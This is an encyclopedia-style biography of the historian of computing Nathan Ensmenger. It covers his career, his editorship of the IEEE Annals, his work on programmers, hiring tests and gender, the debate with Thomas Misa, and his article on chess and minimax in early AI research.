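# Nathan Ensmenger, historian of computing: career, books and research

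## Education, university posts and editorial work

Nathan Ensmenger is a historian of computing and an associate professor of informatics at Indiana University's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering. He writes mainly about the people involved with computers, especially the programmers who turned the computer from a laboratory instrument into an ordinary part of business. His best-known book, *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), is about those programmers. Since about 2013 he has also studied how computers harm the natural environment.

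Some of Ensmenger's work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). In an article on computer chess, published online in 2011, he examines what happened to a research field that took one game as its standard test. His later projects deal with the resources that AI systems consume and the factions in the public argument about AI. In November 2018 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge University, brought historians and practitioners together for two days. Ensmenger sat on the opening panel, "The Future of Artificial Intelligence: Views from History" (Ensmenger, 2018).

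Ensmenger's doctorate is in the history and sociology of science. Scholars in this discipline study how people make scientific and technical knowledge, and the institutions where they make it. They ask who paid for a successful theory or machine, who had to be persuaded, and what counted as good evidence at the time. The discipline overlaps with the wider field of science and technology studies (STS), whose scholars examine how social choices shape science and technology and how they affect society.

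Social historians of computing ask who did the work, who gained authority from it and whom the profession left out. The more familiar histories go from one famous computer to the next and attach a genius or a founder to each. By 2004 Ensmenger was arguing for a social history of computing in "Power to the people", a short piece in the field's main journal. In another essay there, published in late 2011 soon after Steve Jobs died, he criticised the popular attention to "computing celebrities" such as Jobs and Bill Gates. On his website, Ensmenger (2012) compares this attention to the early history of science, with its mostly apocryphal tales of Newton's apple and Archimedes' bathtub. He argues that historians of computing could still use the popularity of biography while getting past its limits, as historians of science learned to do.

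A historian's choice of subject affects what they notice. In an interview on Indiana University's *About Professor Ensmenger*, Ensmenger says that most software developers spend their time maintaining existing programs. A history of inventions would include almost none of these developers.

### From engineering to history

Before turning to history, Ensmenger took a bachelor's degree in civil engineering and operations research at Princeton University in 1994. Operations research is the mathematics of planning and allocation in large organisations. He concentrated on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement in one narrow area. The builder of such a system interviews a specialist and records their knowledge, typically as if-then rules, which the program applies to new cases to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. Expert systems were the main commercial product of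 AI research in the 1980s.

He then worked in the software industry "for many years", according to his own biography, *About Professor Ensmenger*. The clients included the accounting firms Deloitte & Touche and Ernst & Young, Bank of America and the National Association of Manufacturers. The biography has no dates for this work, but he held a master's degree in history by 1998, so some of it probably overlapped with his graduate study.

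Ensmenger first learned about the history of computing from *Computer: A History of the Information Machine*, a textbook that Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray published in 1996. In a website post on the book's third edition, Ensmenger (2013) calls it his model of scholarship that is both learned and readable. By then he was a co-author of the book.

Ensmenger received an MA in history and sociology of science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1998 and a PhD in 2001. During graduate school he also studied with Michael Mahoney, a Princeton historian of mathematics and computing who later became a friend and colleague. Mahoney held that nobody would see what was revolutionary about the computer until computing had a proper history. Ensmenger quoted the remark approvingly in his 2011 *Science* review of a posthumous collection of Mahoney's essays.

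His dissertation, which ProQuest lists under the year 2001, is titled *From "black art" to industrial discipline: The software crisis and the management of programmers*. "Software crisis" is the industry's name for the complaint that programs arrive late, cost more than planned and work badly. In *Software as Labor Process*, an essay from Ensmenger's Pennsylvania years, he and Aspray observe that this complaint is nearly as old as software and has hardly changed since. They connect it with what the industry called its "labor problem", which included an acute shortage of programmers. The dissertation takes the same angle, as the phrase "the management of programmers" in its title shows.

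In a 2010 draft of *Dijkstra's Crisis*, the historian Thomas Haigh cites Ensmenger's thesis on the software crisis alongside two earlier ones, by Eloina Pelaez (Edinburgh, 1988) and Stuart Shapiro (Carnegie Mellon, 1990).

Ensmenger traces the project to his first talk, which he gave about 25 years ago at a workshop on the history of software at the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, a computer museum in Paderborn, Germany. Ensmenger (2026) recalls that the talk became the basis of his first major publication, his dissertation and his first book. An article on whether programming counted as a profession followed at the end of 2001, and a 2003 article in the *International Review of Social History* already had the phrase "computer boys" in its title. He also reviewed regularly for history journals. Most of the books were about computer firms and pioneers, but in 2008 he reviewed J. Storrs Hall's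 *Beyond AI*, which is about giving machines a conscience.

### Pennsylvania, Texas and Indiana

After his PhD, Ensmenger stayed at Pennsylvania and taught for a decade in its Science, Technology, and Society program. According to his author page for the 2010 book, he also regularly taught engineering ethics and professionalism to engineering students, and gave courses in an executive doctoral program at the Wharton School, the university's business school. The university denied him tenure, as the student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, reported in *Professor denied tenure after founding major* (2011). John Tresch, then an assistant professor in the same department, wrote to the newspaper after the decision and credited Ensmenger with co-founding the undergraduate program and building it from scratch.

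Ensmenger's next post, at the School of Information of the University of Texas at Austin, lasted about a year. The chess article, which appeared online in October 2011, lists a Texas address. In January 2012 he was teaching the second part of a doctoral seminar on research and theory at the school, and by February he was describing his Pennsylvania co-authors on a law review article as former colleagues. In *Go Hoosiers!*, Ensmenger (2012) dates his move to Indiana University's School of Informatics and Computing, as it was then called, to the beginning of June 2012.

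Ensmenger still works at Indiana University, where the Department of History and Philosophy of Science made him an adjunct associate professor in February 2014 (Ensmenger 2014). He has also been a fellow of Indiana's Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, which studies how computer systems and organisations affect each other. Earlier, while training and teaching at the University of Pennsylvania, he held a Mellon fellowship in the humanities there and the Tomash Fellowship in the History of Information Processing. The Charles Babbage Institute, an archive and research centre at the University of Minnesota, awards the Tomash Fellowship to support dissertation research on computing.

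### Editing the *Annals*

From 2015 Ensmenger edited the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, a quarterly that began in 1979. Swansea University's *IEEE Editor in Chief appointed* (2024), a notice about a later editor, calls it the world's primary scholarly journal on the subject. The IEEE Computer Society (2023), a membership body for computing professionals, publishes the journal and defines its scope to include the economic, political and cultural history of computers as well as the technical. The journal carries both research articles by historians and first-hand accounts by computing pioneers.

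SIGCIS's call for applicants, posted to a mailing list for historians of computing, describes the duties of the editor in chief of the *Annals of the History of Computing*. The editor solicits manuscripts and helps authors get them into print, appoints the editorial board with a steering committee's agreement, chooses reviewers with the board's help, seeks proposals for special issues and settles disputes. The editor must also meet firm deadlines with a board of volunteers.

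Ensmenger had published in the journal since 2001 and was its associate editor in chief in 2014. Dave Walden, a retired computer engineer, was acting editor that year, from June to December according to his own record of his IEEE work. Late in the year, Walden announced Ensmenger's appointment, effective 1 January 2015, in *a significant note and two lesser notes*.

*From the Editor's Desk* (2014), an editorial of which Walden and Ensmenger each wrote half, shows the dispute the new editor faced. Donald Knuth, a highly respected computer scientist, had complained in a lecture that historians no longer wrote the technical history he wanted to read. He was criticizing a 2007 article in which Campbell-Kelly described how historians of software had moved from technical matters towards industry and society. Walden answered that the *Annals* wanted both kinds of history, and that readers who wanted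 more of either should send in a draft.

Ensmenger's half introduces the issue's articles and gives a fair idea of his taste. He starts with a paper on the first Monte Carlo simulations (calculations that use random sampling) run on the early computer ENIAC. The paper is very technical, as Knuth would want, but Ensmenger also draws out Klara von Neumann's surprisingly central part in the work. He explains why industry needed to solve colour matching for dyes and paints, a problem he admits might look obscure. He comes closest to setting out a programme at the end, where he presents an article on a home-grown Indian microcomputer of the late 1970s as part of an effort to give the history of computing a "truly global perspective".

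Judging by the contents lists, he kept to that course as chief editor. The July 2015 issue, which Ensmenger introduced in *From the Editor's Desk*, had articles on software and intellectual property and on the difficulty of writing contemporary history, but also one on computing prime numbers with ENIAC and its British counterpart EDSAC, and a veteran's account of a 1960s IBM project. The next year's volume, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp as *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing, Volume 38*, had a special issue on East Asia, with articles on the traffic control system of Japan's bullet trains, laptop manufacturing in Taiwan and a national dispute in Korea over how to encode the alphabet. The volume also contained an essay on postcolonial histories of computing, one on the difficulty of writing a history of machine learning, and a set of articles on computer security.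 Ensmenger shares the credit with guest editors, who put together the East Asian issue and the security articles. Only two of that year's four issues have an editorial under his name. His editorials mostly introduce articles, and he made his case for a wider history more through the choice of those articles than by arguing for it directly.

He served two terms as editor in chief, the most the rules allowed. The call for a successor had a deadline of 15 March 2018, and the society's editors normally start on 1 January, so his tenure most likely ended that December. In *Prof. Con Diaz named Editor in Chief*, UC Davis announced the appointment of Gerardo Con Diaz, whose article on a Supreme Court case about software patents Ensmenger had published in 2016.

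Ensmenger also sits on the editorial board of *Information & Culture* and is a contributing editor of *Technology and Culture*, the journal of the Society for the History of Technology. In a 2012 essay in *Technology and Culture*, he reviewed existing histories of computing and asked for more attention to how computers change the way people work.

### Teaching and the Serve AI project

Ensmenger has been proudest of "The Information Age", a history of computing course for undergraduates. It had almost 300 students the last time he taught it at Pennsylvania. In 2013 *ACM Inroads*, a magazine for computer science teachers, used it as an example in an article on why some history of computing courses succeed and others do not. He brought it to Indiana in the spring of 2014. His other courses there have included information ethics, a general education course on the "information society", and one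 on how organisations change, or fail to, when they install new information systems. In 2018 he added a graduate seminar on computing and the environment, which grew out of his research.

At Indiana he works with doctoral students in a group called Computing, Culture and Society. The group's laboratory had its first major publication in April 2026, a conference paper that Ensmenger wrote with James Tanfield-Taylor, Ashlee Mirizio and Bryce Greene. An earlier doctoral student, Richard Knepper, finished in 2017 with a dissertation on XSEDE, a network of American research supercomputers.

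In *Serve AI grant project*, Ensmenger (2025) announced a $90,000 grant from the public interest technology program of New America, a think tank in Washington. For the Serve AI project, almost 20 students had spent the previous year building generative AI tools for the Bloomington community with the university's Serve IT Clinic. The clinic sends teams of student interns, who earn course credit, to small nonprofits that often cannot afford technical staff. According to the clinic's *The Serve IT Mission*, the interns ordinarily build websites and databases, do graphic design and provide hardware, and they learn to listen to what a client needs before they build anything. Ensmenger names no individual tool and gives no results from the organisations that were to use them, so the announcement does not show how well the tools worked.

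The sum was typical for this kind of work. In 2024 the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities that runs a yearly grant competition, divided just under $1 million among ten projects, according to Case Western Reserve University's notice of one of the awards (2024).

In 2017 Ensmenger's school gave him its Champion of Inclusion award. Indiana University gave him a Trustees Teaching Award for 2025-2026, ten years after his first. On 1 July 2026 he succeeded Paul Macklin as an associate dean of the Luddy School. His announcement gives the title as Associate Dean for Undergraduate Research, but the biographical note on the same website has "Undergraduate Education", so the exact title is uncertain.

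## Programmers, expertise and gender: the books of 2010 and 2013

*The Computer Boys Take Over*, which MIT Press published in 2010, is a history of programming as a job, mostly in American business between the 1940s and about 1970. Ensmenger presents these years as a long dispute over who should control the work. Corporate managers wanted it to be cheap and predictable, programmers thought of it as a craft, and academic computer scientists were trying to turn it into a science.

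People at the time called the new specialists "computer boys". In *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014), a post on his website, Ensmenger says he chose the name for its mixture of awe, suspicion and derision. He also meant it more literally, since he believes that the culture of computing became male during the late 1950s and 1960s. Reviewers mostly accepted his account of the workplace dispute. His claim about gender is more contested, because Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, has since counted the women among some 50,000 names in records from the period.

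### From clerical job to "software crisis"

In the 1940s, scientists and engineers expected programming to be clerical work. They would decide what the computer should calculate, and someone else would write out the instructions. They gave this job to women, most famously on ENIAC, and it was much harder than they had expected. Impellizeri (2011), reviewing the book in *Essays in History*, describes the unreliable hardware and the hours programmers spent looking for errors. By the 1950s good programmers had a reputation for ingenuity, and John Backus, who led the development of the programming language Fortran, called their work a "black art".

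Companies then began to buy computers in large numbers. In 1954 General Electric's appliance plant in Louisville, Kentucky, became the first American site to run a regular administrative task on an electronic computer. According to Haigh's *Masculinity and the Machine Man* (2010), thousands of firms followed within five years. Each had to write nearly all of its own programs, because the market for ready-made software only began to develop in the 1970s. This created a shortage of programmers. Ensmenger writes in *Programmer aptitude?*, on The Computer Boys, his website for the book, that by 1967 the United States had at least 100,000 programmers and people in the industry thought it needed another 50,000 immediately. *Fortune* magazine reported that programming had probably become the country's highest-paid technical occupation.

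The shortage of programmers gave them more power than their place in the company would suggest. A manager could not easily replace them, and often could not judge whether a program was late for a good reason. *Letting the 'computer boys' take over: Technology and the politics of organizational transformation* (Ensmenger, 2003) had already treated the computer's arrival as a matter of company politics. The book places those politics in a longer history, with chapters on hiring, programming languages, computer science and the professional societies.

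Managers called their predicament a "software crisis". According to Ensmenger, the phrase first appeared in print in a 1966 *Business Week* article on the shortage of programmers, so it began as a complaint about staff. One remedy was to make the work more routine. Companies adopted programming languages partly to save money, hoping for quicker coding and a body of knowledge that all programmers would share. Ensmenger likens this to the factory methods of Frederick Taylor and Henry Ford, who broke skilled work into standard steps that management could control. The languages made programmers' work easier, but they did not give managers the control they wanted, and programmers mostly chose among them by personal preference. In 1968 a NATO conference promoted another remedy, "software engineering", a name that reflected the hope that programming could become less of an art.

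Many people in the field also wanted firmer standards, but they wanted to set them themselves, as a profession with its own qualifications. The Data Processing Management Association, whose members ran business installations, introduced a certificate in the early 1960s, modelled on the one for public accountants. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) had a more theoretical idea of what a computer specialist should know. Academics looked down on business programmers, who thought computer science was abstract and irrelevant. The two societies never agreed on standards, and the attempt to make programming a recognised profession failed.

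Ensmenger uses this history to explain why people in such a fast-changing industry have complained of a software crisis for decades. In his account, they were arguing about authority as well as technical problems, so better tools and programming languages could not end the dispute.

### How employers chose programmers

Employers had to pick programmers before anybody knew what made a good one. Most assumed the talent was inborn and they only had to find it. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) recounts two of the odder searches described in Ensmenger's book. In 1956 IBM advertised in the *New York Times* and elsewhere for people who liked music or chess, or who had "a lively imagination". The first advertisements brought in two applicants new to programming, one of whom succeeded. In 1968 recruiters tested inmates of Sing Sing prison and offered the good candidates jobs on their release.

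Most firms relied on aptitude tests. By 1962 an estimated 80% of businesses used one when hiring programmers, and half of those used the IBM Programmer Aptitude Test, which comes to two businesses in five. The software consultancy Thoughtworks puts the number of people who took the IBM test in 1967 alone at 700,000, about seven for every programmer then at work. Many of the tests in use consisted of logical and mathematical puzzles. One advocate told employers to "look for the chess player", and to prefer people who liked intellectual challenges to people who liked dealing with others. (Researchers in artificial intelligence were also using chess, as a test for machines.)

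Ensmenger thinks these tests favoured men, according to Stanford University's report of a talk he gave there. Men were more likely to have taken mathematics at school, though there was little evidence that much business programming needed it. Men could also get the answers, which circulated in college fraternities and in the lodges of the Elks, a men's club. By the late 1960s the tests had become something of a joke in the trade, but firms with many applicants to sort had nothing better.

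A second kind of test measured personality and interests. In 1964 and 1965 the psychologists William Cannon and Dallis Perry studied programmers for the System Development Corporation, a large software company, using the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a long questionnaire about likes and dislikes. Its scoring key for each occupation awards points for answers that are more typical of people in that occupation than of people in general. Blopig (2022), a research group's blog, quotes an account that says the sample included 1,200 men among 1,400 people. Cannon and Perry found that programmers resembled other white-collar professionals in most respects, but showed "disinterest in people" and disliked close personal interaction. Ensmenger traces the stereotype of the antisocial male programmer to such profiles.

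Such a key measures how closely an applicant resembles the people already in the job. If employers hire by it, the people they hire become the model for the next key. This can shut people out without improving anything, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply for programming jobs, and that half of each group would do the work well. The firm hires only applicants who enjoy chess problems, which 40% of the men and 20% of the women do, but enjoying them is unrelated to how well someone does the job. The firm therefore hires 200 men and 100 women, and half of them do the work well, the same proportion it would expect from hiring at random.

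A psychologist now surveys these 300 employees to profile programmers. Two-thirds of them are men, so any taste more common among men will look typical of programmers. If 50% of men and 20% of women like tinkering with radios, whether or not they like chess, then 35% of the applicants like it but 40% of the staff do, so the psychologist adds radios to the profile. When another 500 men and 500 women apply, the firm looks for both tastes and finds them in 100 men and 20 women. Women's share of the new hires has fallen from a third to a sixth. Half of the new hires still do well, and the firm never learns that it turned away 240 capable women, because it never sees them work.

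The real tests were probably not as useless as these. Psychologists in the 1960s found that reasoning tests could predict results in training and on sample tasks. Employers also knew that the tests needed checking. For *Computer Personnel Research Group Programmer Performance Prediction Study* (1964), Reinstedt, Hammidi and colleagues gave the IBM test and the Strong questionnaire to 534 programmers at 24 companies to compare the scores with ratings of their work.

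The evidence for this mechanism also has gaps. The 80% figure covers aptitude tests and does not show how many employers used personality profiles. Cannon and Perry's key came too late to affect hiring in the 1950s. According to *Vocational Interests and Success of Computer Programmers* (1967), a follow-up paper, they intended it for counselling and guidance as well as recruiting. The male profile did not depend on an unusual sample, since women made up about 14% of the people they studied, close to women's share of programmers in a 1960 trade survey.

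The stereotype of programmers was more extreme than the test results. In 1968 the consultant Dick Brandon described the average programmer as egocentric, slightly neurotic and sometimes mildly paranoid. *Are programmers paranoid?*, a paper from the following years, compared this description with data from psychological tests. The data processors differed from other professionals in their needs and interests, but they did not have the interests that seemed to go with paranoia or schizophrenia.

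### Was programming "made masculine"?

*Making Programming Masculine*, a chapter Ensmenger published in the same year as the book, starts with Lois Mandel's article "The Computer Girls", from the April 1967 issue of *Cosmopolitan*. Mandel reported that more than 20,000 American women were working as programmers and that employers wanted 20,000 more. She quoted the computer pioneer Grace Hopper, who compared programming to planning a dinner and called women "naturals" at it. Ensmenger asks how the public came, within a few decades, to picture the typical programmer as a man.

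Ensmenger argues that programming shifted from women's work to men's as it rose in status. In the abstract of a 2008 version of the chapter, he describes early coding as an "inherently feminized occupation", badly paid and largely invisible, and argues that making it a profession also meant making it masculine. Employers' tests contributed to this, whether or not anyone intended it. In a 2015 sequel in the journal *Osiris*, Ensmenger gives male programmers a more active role, arguing that they claimed authority by turning artistic genius, eccentricity and a dislike of company into signs of expertise.

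Misa edited *Gender Codes* (2010), in which the chapter appeared, and later became the chapter's main critic. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021), he counted women's first names in the records of the ACM and of six user groups, associations of customers who met to exchange programs and put pressure on manufacturers. In 1948 the ACM had 27 women among the 357 members whose first names are known, or 7.6%. Women's share of the people in his records stayed between zero and about 10% until around 1960, then rose to between 12% and 20% by the end of the 1970s. At meetings for users of one popular software package, it reached 30% in 1980. It fell in only one group, for users of Digital Equipment's computers, from 9.5% in 1968 to 8.2% in 1976.

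On these figures, women were entering computing during the decades when men are supposed to have pushed them out. Misa dates their departure to after the mid-1980s, when their share of the computing workforce peaked at 38%, before falling to 27% by 2011. He also checked a 1974 trade report that Ensmenger had used for the claim that women were over 30% of programmers, and found women mentioned on only two pages. One mention was about a single programming group at IBM, and the other was speculation about women in the role of "mother". In *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024), Misa says the lack of figures from before the 1970s had left room for "creative speculation".

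Misa's later counts concern researchers. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias within Computer Science* (2024), he found that women's share of research authorship grew in all 13 of the ACM's founding interest groups between 1970 and 2000. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), he reports that women's share rose from under 10% to over 20% at the field's main conference between 1976 and 2010. These results fit his case, but they provide little evidence about the commercial programmers of the 1950s and 1960s whom Ensmenger studies.

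Ensmenger's best figure on the other side predates Misa's article. It appears in a post on The Computer Boys about I. J. Seligsohn's 1967 careers guide, in which Ensmenger found many stories of women programmers. Rita McCabe, then IBM's director for systems personnel, estimated that 1,200 of the company's 2,500 programmers were women. That is 48%, but it is one manager's estimate for one company, and Seligsohn worked in public relations at IBM.

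| Years | People counted | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1952 | ACM members | about 8% | Misa |
| 1960 | Programmers at almost 500 companies | under 15% | Haigh |
| Mid-1960s | Programmers at IBM | 48% (one estimate) | The Computer Boys |
| 1970 | Programmers in the US census | 23% | Haigh |
| Late 1970s | People in user groups | roughly 12–20% | Misa |
| 1982 | Programmers in a federal survey | 34% | Haigh |

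User groups are an imperfect sample, as Misa concedes, because firms probably sent their more senior people to meetings and seldom their badly paid coders. The census does not have this weakness, and it also gives a figure far below half, as do Ensmenger's own sources. If there were about 20,000 women programmers in 1967 and at least 100,000 programmers altogether, women were about a fifth of the total. These numbers contradict the idea that women once made up a third or half of all programmers and that men drove them out in the 1960s and 1970s. They also raise a problem for the hiring loop. The tests may have slowed women's entry into programming, but the demand for programmers was evidently strong enough to outweigh their effect.

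Haigh offers a better explanation for business computing, where most of the jobs were. Programming there grew out of punched-card departments, not out of the work of the women of ENIAC. In these departments, women typed data onto cards and mostly men ran the machines. In a 1958 survey of Oklahoma City, all of the keypunch workers were women, as were 24% of the machine operators and 10% of the supervisors. Firms placed the new job of programmer between the machine operator and the systems analyst, both usually men, and the same division of work between men and women carried over. Supervisors then had a reason to maintain this division, because they feared their own work would lose status if it was confused with clerical work. By 1970 women were still 89% of keypunch operators but only 14% of systems analysts.

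Much of Ensmenger's argument is compatible with this. He could still be right that employers and programmers made masculinity part of what it meant to be an expert, even while the number of women was growing. His account of the stereotype and Misa's account of the later decline also overlap in the early 1980s. Ensmenger's *Osiris* article follows the antisocial "computer bum" from university laboratories into press coverage of hackers, and Misa suspects that the celebration of male "nerds", along with personal computers and video games, helped drive women away later in that decade.

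### Reviews of the 2010 book

Most reviewers liked *The Computer Boys Take Over*. Impellizeri recommended it to historians of both labour and computing, and praised Ensmenger's use of trade magazines and conference proceedings. The *Annals* reviewer called it "both scholarly and a pleasure to read", and the reviewer for the British professional body for computing thought it a "must read" for programmers. Ensmenger chose these last two quotations for his own website, so they are probably the most favourable lines from those reviews.

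Stenger (2010), a retired software developer who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, found it interesting and "often-exasperating". He objected that the history stops around 1970 for no stated reason, before packaged software and desktop computers. He also complained that one quotation from the computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes appears four times and that Ensmenger twice summarises the *Cosmopolitan* article at length. The footnotes misspell many authors' names, and Ensmenger says Fred Brooks managed IBM's operating system project in the late 1960s, though Brooks left the company in 1965. Stenger thought the book very accurate otherwise.

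The book's early stopping point matters most for its argument about gender, because women's share of programming jobs was still growing at that point. Ensmenger wrote the *Osiris* article partly to carry the story on to the early 1980s. *A review of Nathan Ensmenger, The Computer Boys Take Over* (2013), in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, is warm about the book but finds its argument about gender unfinished, because Ensmenger never quite settles where the "computer girls" went. The reviewer also wanted a method for building software differently, once Ensmenger had shown that social choices shape software.

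### The textbook of 2013

Ensmenger's next book was the third edition of *Computer: A History of the Information Machine* (2013), the textbook that had introduced him to the subject. He and Jeffrey Yost joined Campbell-Kelly and Aspray in writing it. It covers a much longer period than *The Computer Boys*, from Charles Babbage's calculating engines and the clerks who did sums by hand to the internet. In a 1998 review of the first edition, Michael Mahoney called it a broad-brush picture of computing, "or rather of the computer industry".

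The second edition, in 2004, added material on the internet and the World Wide Web. The third extended the history to social networking and revised the early chapters to reflect newer research. Descriptions of the third edition credit Ensmenger and Yost together, so it is hard to tell which changes were his. Ensmenger did not co-write the fourth edition, published in 2023. Campbell-Kelly, Aspray and Yost wrote it with Honghong Tinn and Gerardo Con Diaz, Ensmenger's successor at the *Annals*.

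## Chess as the test case of artificial intelligence: the article of 2012

The employers who looked for chess players in the 1960s took skill at the game as a sign of general intelligence, and early AI researchers assumed the same of machines. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) examines how this assumption affected their field. He argues that chess gave AI a steady run of victories but very little theory, and he mostly blames minimax, a search procedure.

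The article appeared in print in the February 2012 issue of *Social Studies of Science*. It won the 2013 Maurice Daumas Prize for articles on the history of technology, as Ensmenger notes in *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011), a post on his website.

### Kronrod's remark and Kohler's flies

In 1965 the mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time at a physics institute in Moscow to play correspondence chess. According to Ensmenger, Kronrod answered that chess was "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", referring to the fruit fly on which early geneticists did most of their experiments. This did not persuade the physicists, and Ensmenger says Kronrod eventually lost the directorship of the institute because of their complaints.

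The anecdote rests partly on the memory of John McCarthy, a founder of AI whose Stanford group played Kronrod's institute by telegraph. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) says only that Kronrod "may have used" the phrase against the physicists, "probably in 1966". McCarthy explains the comparison by noting that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can breed a generation of flies in two weeks and keep thousands in a bottle. Chess likewise seemed simple enough to formalise and hard enough to be interesting.

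Ensmenger uses Robert Kohler's *Lords of the Fly* (1994), a history of fruit fly genetics, to take the analogy further than AI researchers did. Kohler showed that the fly succeeded partly because it fitted the routines of a university laboratory so well. Geneticists then bred the variable wild insect into a standard one that suited their methods. Choosing the fly also affected which questions they asked. Research on how traits pass from parents to offspring flourished, while embryology suffered. Ensmenger calls a standard test object of this kind an "experimental technology". He thinks that chess steered AI in a similar way, and that AI researchers in turn changed what it meant to play chess well.

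### How a computer chooses a move

In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Every game of chess must end, so in theory a machine could trace every possible game and play perfectly, but in practice there are too many games. If, as Ensmenger assumes, a player has 38 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player), the number of possible games has 133 digits.

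Shannon described two ways around this. A Type A program examines every move, but only to a fixed depth. A Type B program examines only the promising lines, as strong human players do, and can follow them further. Shannon preferred Type B and expected a Type A program to be slow and weak, but he worked out only Type A in detail.

Shannon's Type A program used minimax, in which the computer builds a tree of moves and replies, stops at a chosen depth, and scores each final position with an evaluation function. A simple function counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and adds points for well-placed pieces. Positive scores favour White. The computer then works backwards through the tree, assuming that each side will pick the continuation best for itself.

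Suppose White has two possible moves, and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 or 0 | 0 |

Move A could lead to the best score in the table, but Black will answer it with the reply worth −2. Black's best reply to move B is worth 0, so White plays B.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer with less work. If the computer examines B first, it calculates that White can guarantee a score of at least 0. It then turns to A and finds the reply worth −2. A can be worth no more than −2, whatever the other reply scores, so the computer drops A without examining it. In a real game this may avoid the need to examine millions of positions. The saving depends on the order of search, and a computer that started with A would have had to score all four replies. Unlike a Type B program, which may discard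 a good move by mistake, alpha-beta discards only lines that cannot change the result.

Searching to a fixed depth can produce the "horizon effect", in which a position may look excellent when the search stops but turn out to be lost one ply later. Programmers reduce the risk by searching further wherever captures or checks are still pending. Ensmenger points out that a programmer needs real knowledge of chess only for the evaluation function, since the rest is mechanical.

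### Why chess and minimax won

Ensmenger looks to the culture around chess to explain why researchers chose it, since checkers, Nim and Go also have clear rules. Chess players had long recorded their games in a standard notation, which gave programmers a large stock of openings, puzzles and past matches that were easy to feed to a computer. Playing by post had accustomed players to opponents they could not see. Numerical ratings and a network of tournaments also let programmers show exactly how much a program had improved.

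Chess also had prestige. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Cold War matches between American and Soviet programs added spectacle. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the mid-1960s, AI researchers arranged for him to play one, and he lost. The researchers made good use of his loss, although Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess and the result had no bearing on his criticism of AI.

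Minimax suited this culture because it was easy to program and hard to break. An enthusiast could change the evaluation function without changing anything else. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory, and his versions for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies. Programs also improved as computers got faster. This visible progress was valuable in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill Report in Britain led to cuts in AI funding. After a minimax program, Chess 4.0, won the ACM's computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

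The high point came in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue used 480 custom chips and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. IBM took it apart soon afterwards, and Ensmenger complains that the company never explained to researchers' satisfaction how the machine worked.

### Victories without theory

Ensmenger argues that computer chess "produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights". He blames minimax more than the game. Psychologists had found that people rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely on recognising patterns, so researchers could learn little about human thought from a program that searched millions of positions. Tournaments made it hard to abandon minimax, since a researcher who tried something more humanlike would usually lose. Ensmenger contrasts computer chess with research on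 the fruit fly. When mapping the fly's chromosomes became routine, geneticists brought in wild flies to study whole populations, but computer chess, he writes, "had no such second act".

Ensmenger supports the charge with other people's criticisms, some of which differ from his own. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review that appeared just after Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics whose practitioners had spent their time "breeding racing Drosophila". He objected to the fixation on tournaments and named three habits of human players that programmers had given up or never developed: ignoring unpromising moves, rejecting a move because a similar one had already failed, and dividing the board into parts. But he still believed in chess as a test. He praised researchers who had used it to study intelligence, and wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing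 power so that programmers would need better ideas.

The sociologist Harry Collins called the machines' triumph a "hollow victory", because AI had strayed from modelling human intelligence. Ensmenger also cites the chess programmers Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy as calling the rise of minimax AI's "fall from grace". They did think it "unfortunate that computer chess was given such a powerful idea so early". In the abstract of their article, however, Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) describe the fall of computer chess from a prominent to a peripheral part of AI, and they see signs of a recovery.

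Ensmenger's larger claim, that chess steered AI as a whole, is unlikely to be true if chess was a peripheral subject. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) records a conference panel at which David Wilkins said that chess research had received little funding. McCarthy remembered a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, who tolerated a student's chess program in the 1970s but asked him not to acknowledge the agency's support. The expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s also owed little to minimax.

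Ensmenger himself seems to have become more cautious about this. In his abstract for a 2010 discussion of the draft at the Philadelphia Area Center for History of Science, he wrote that chess shaped AI research "for several decades", while the published abstract mentions only the 1970s. He gives strong evidence that minimax came to dominate computer chess, but much less that it crowded out other work in AI.

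The panel's remarks also only partly support the charge about theory. Schaeffer complained that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science", and asked why nobody had learned how search and knowledge interact. Yet he credited chess with search methods useful elsewhere, and Wilkins listed several more ideas that had spread from chess to the rest of AI. Schaeffer also doubted that conventional methods would beat the world champion "for a long time to come", but Deep Blue did so six years later.

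### What faster computers bought

Ensmenger repeatedly says that the performance of minimax "scaled linearly" with hardware, which is wrong if taken literally. With 38 legal moves in each position, searching one ply deeper takes up to 38 times the work, so doubling a machine's speed does not double the depth it can search.

Alpha-beta reduces the work added by each extra ply. If the computer always looks at the best move first, it has to consider all of one side's moves but only one good answer to each. Two more plies then multiply the work by about 38, or about 6 per ply. Real programs do not order their moves perfectly, so they save less, but even in the ideal case the work grows exponentially with depth.

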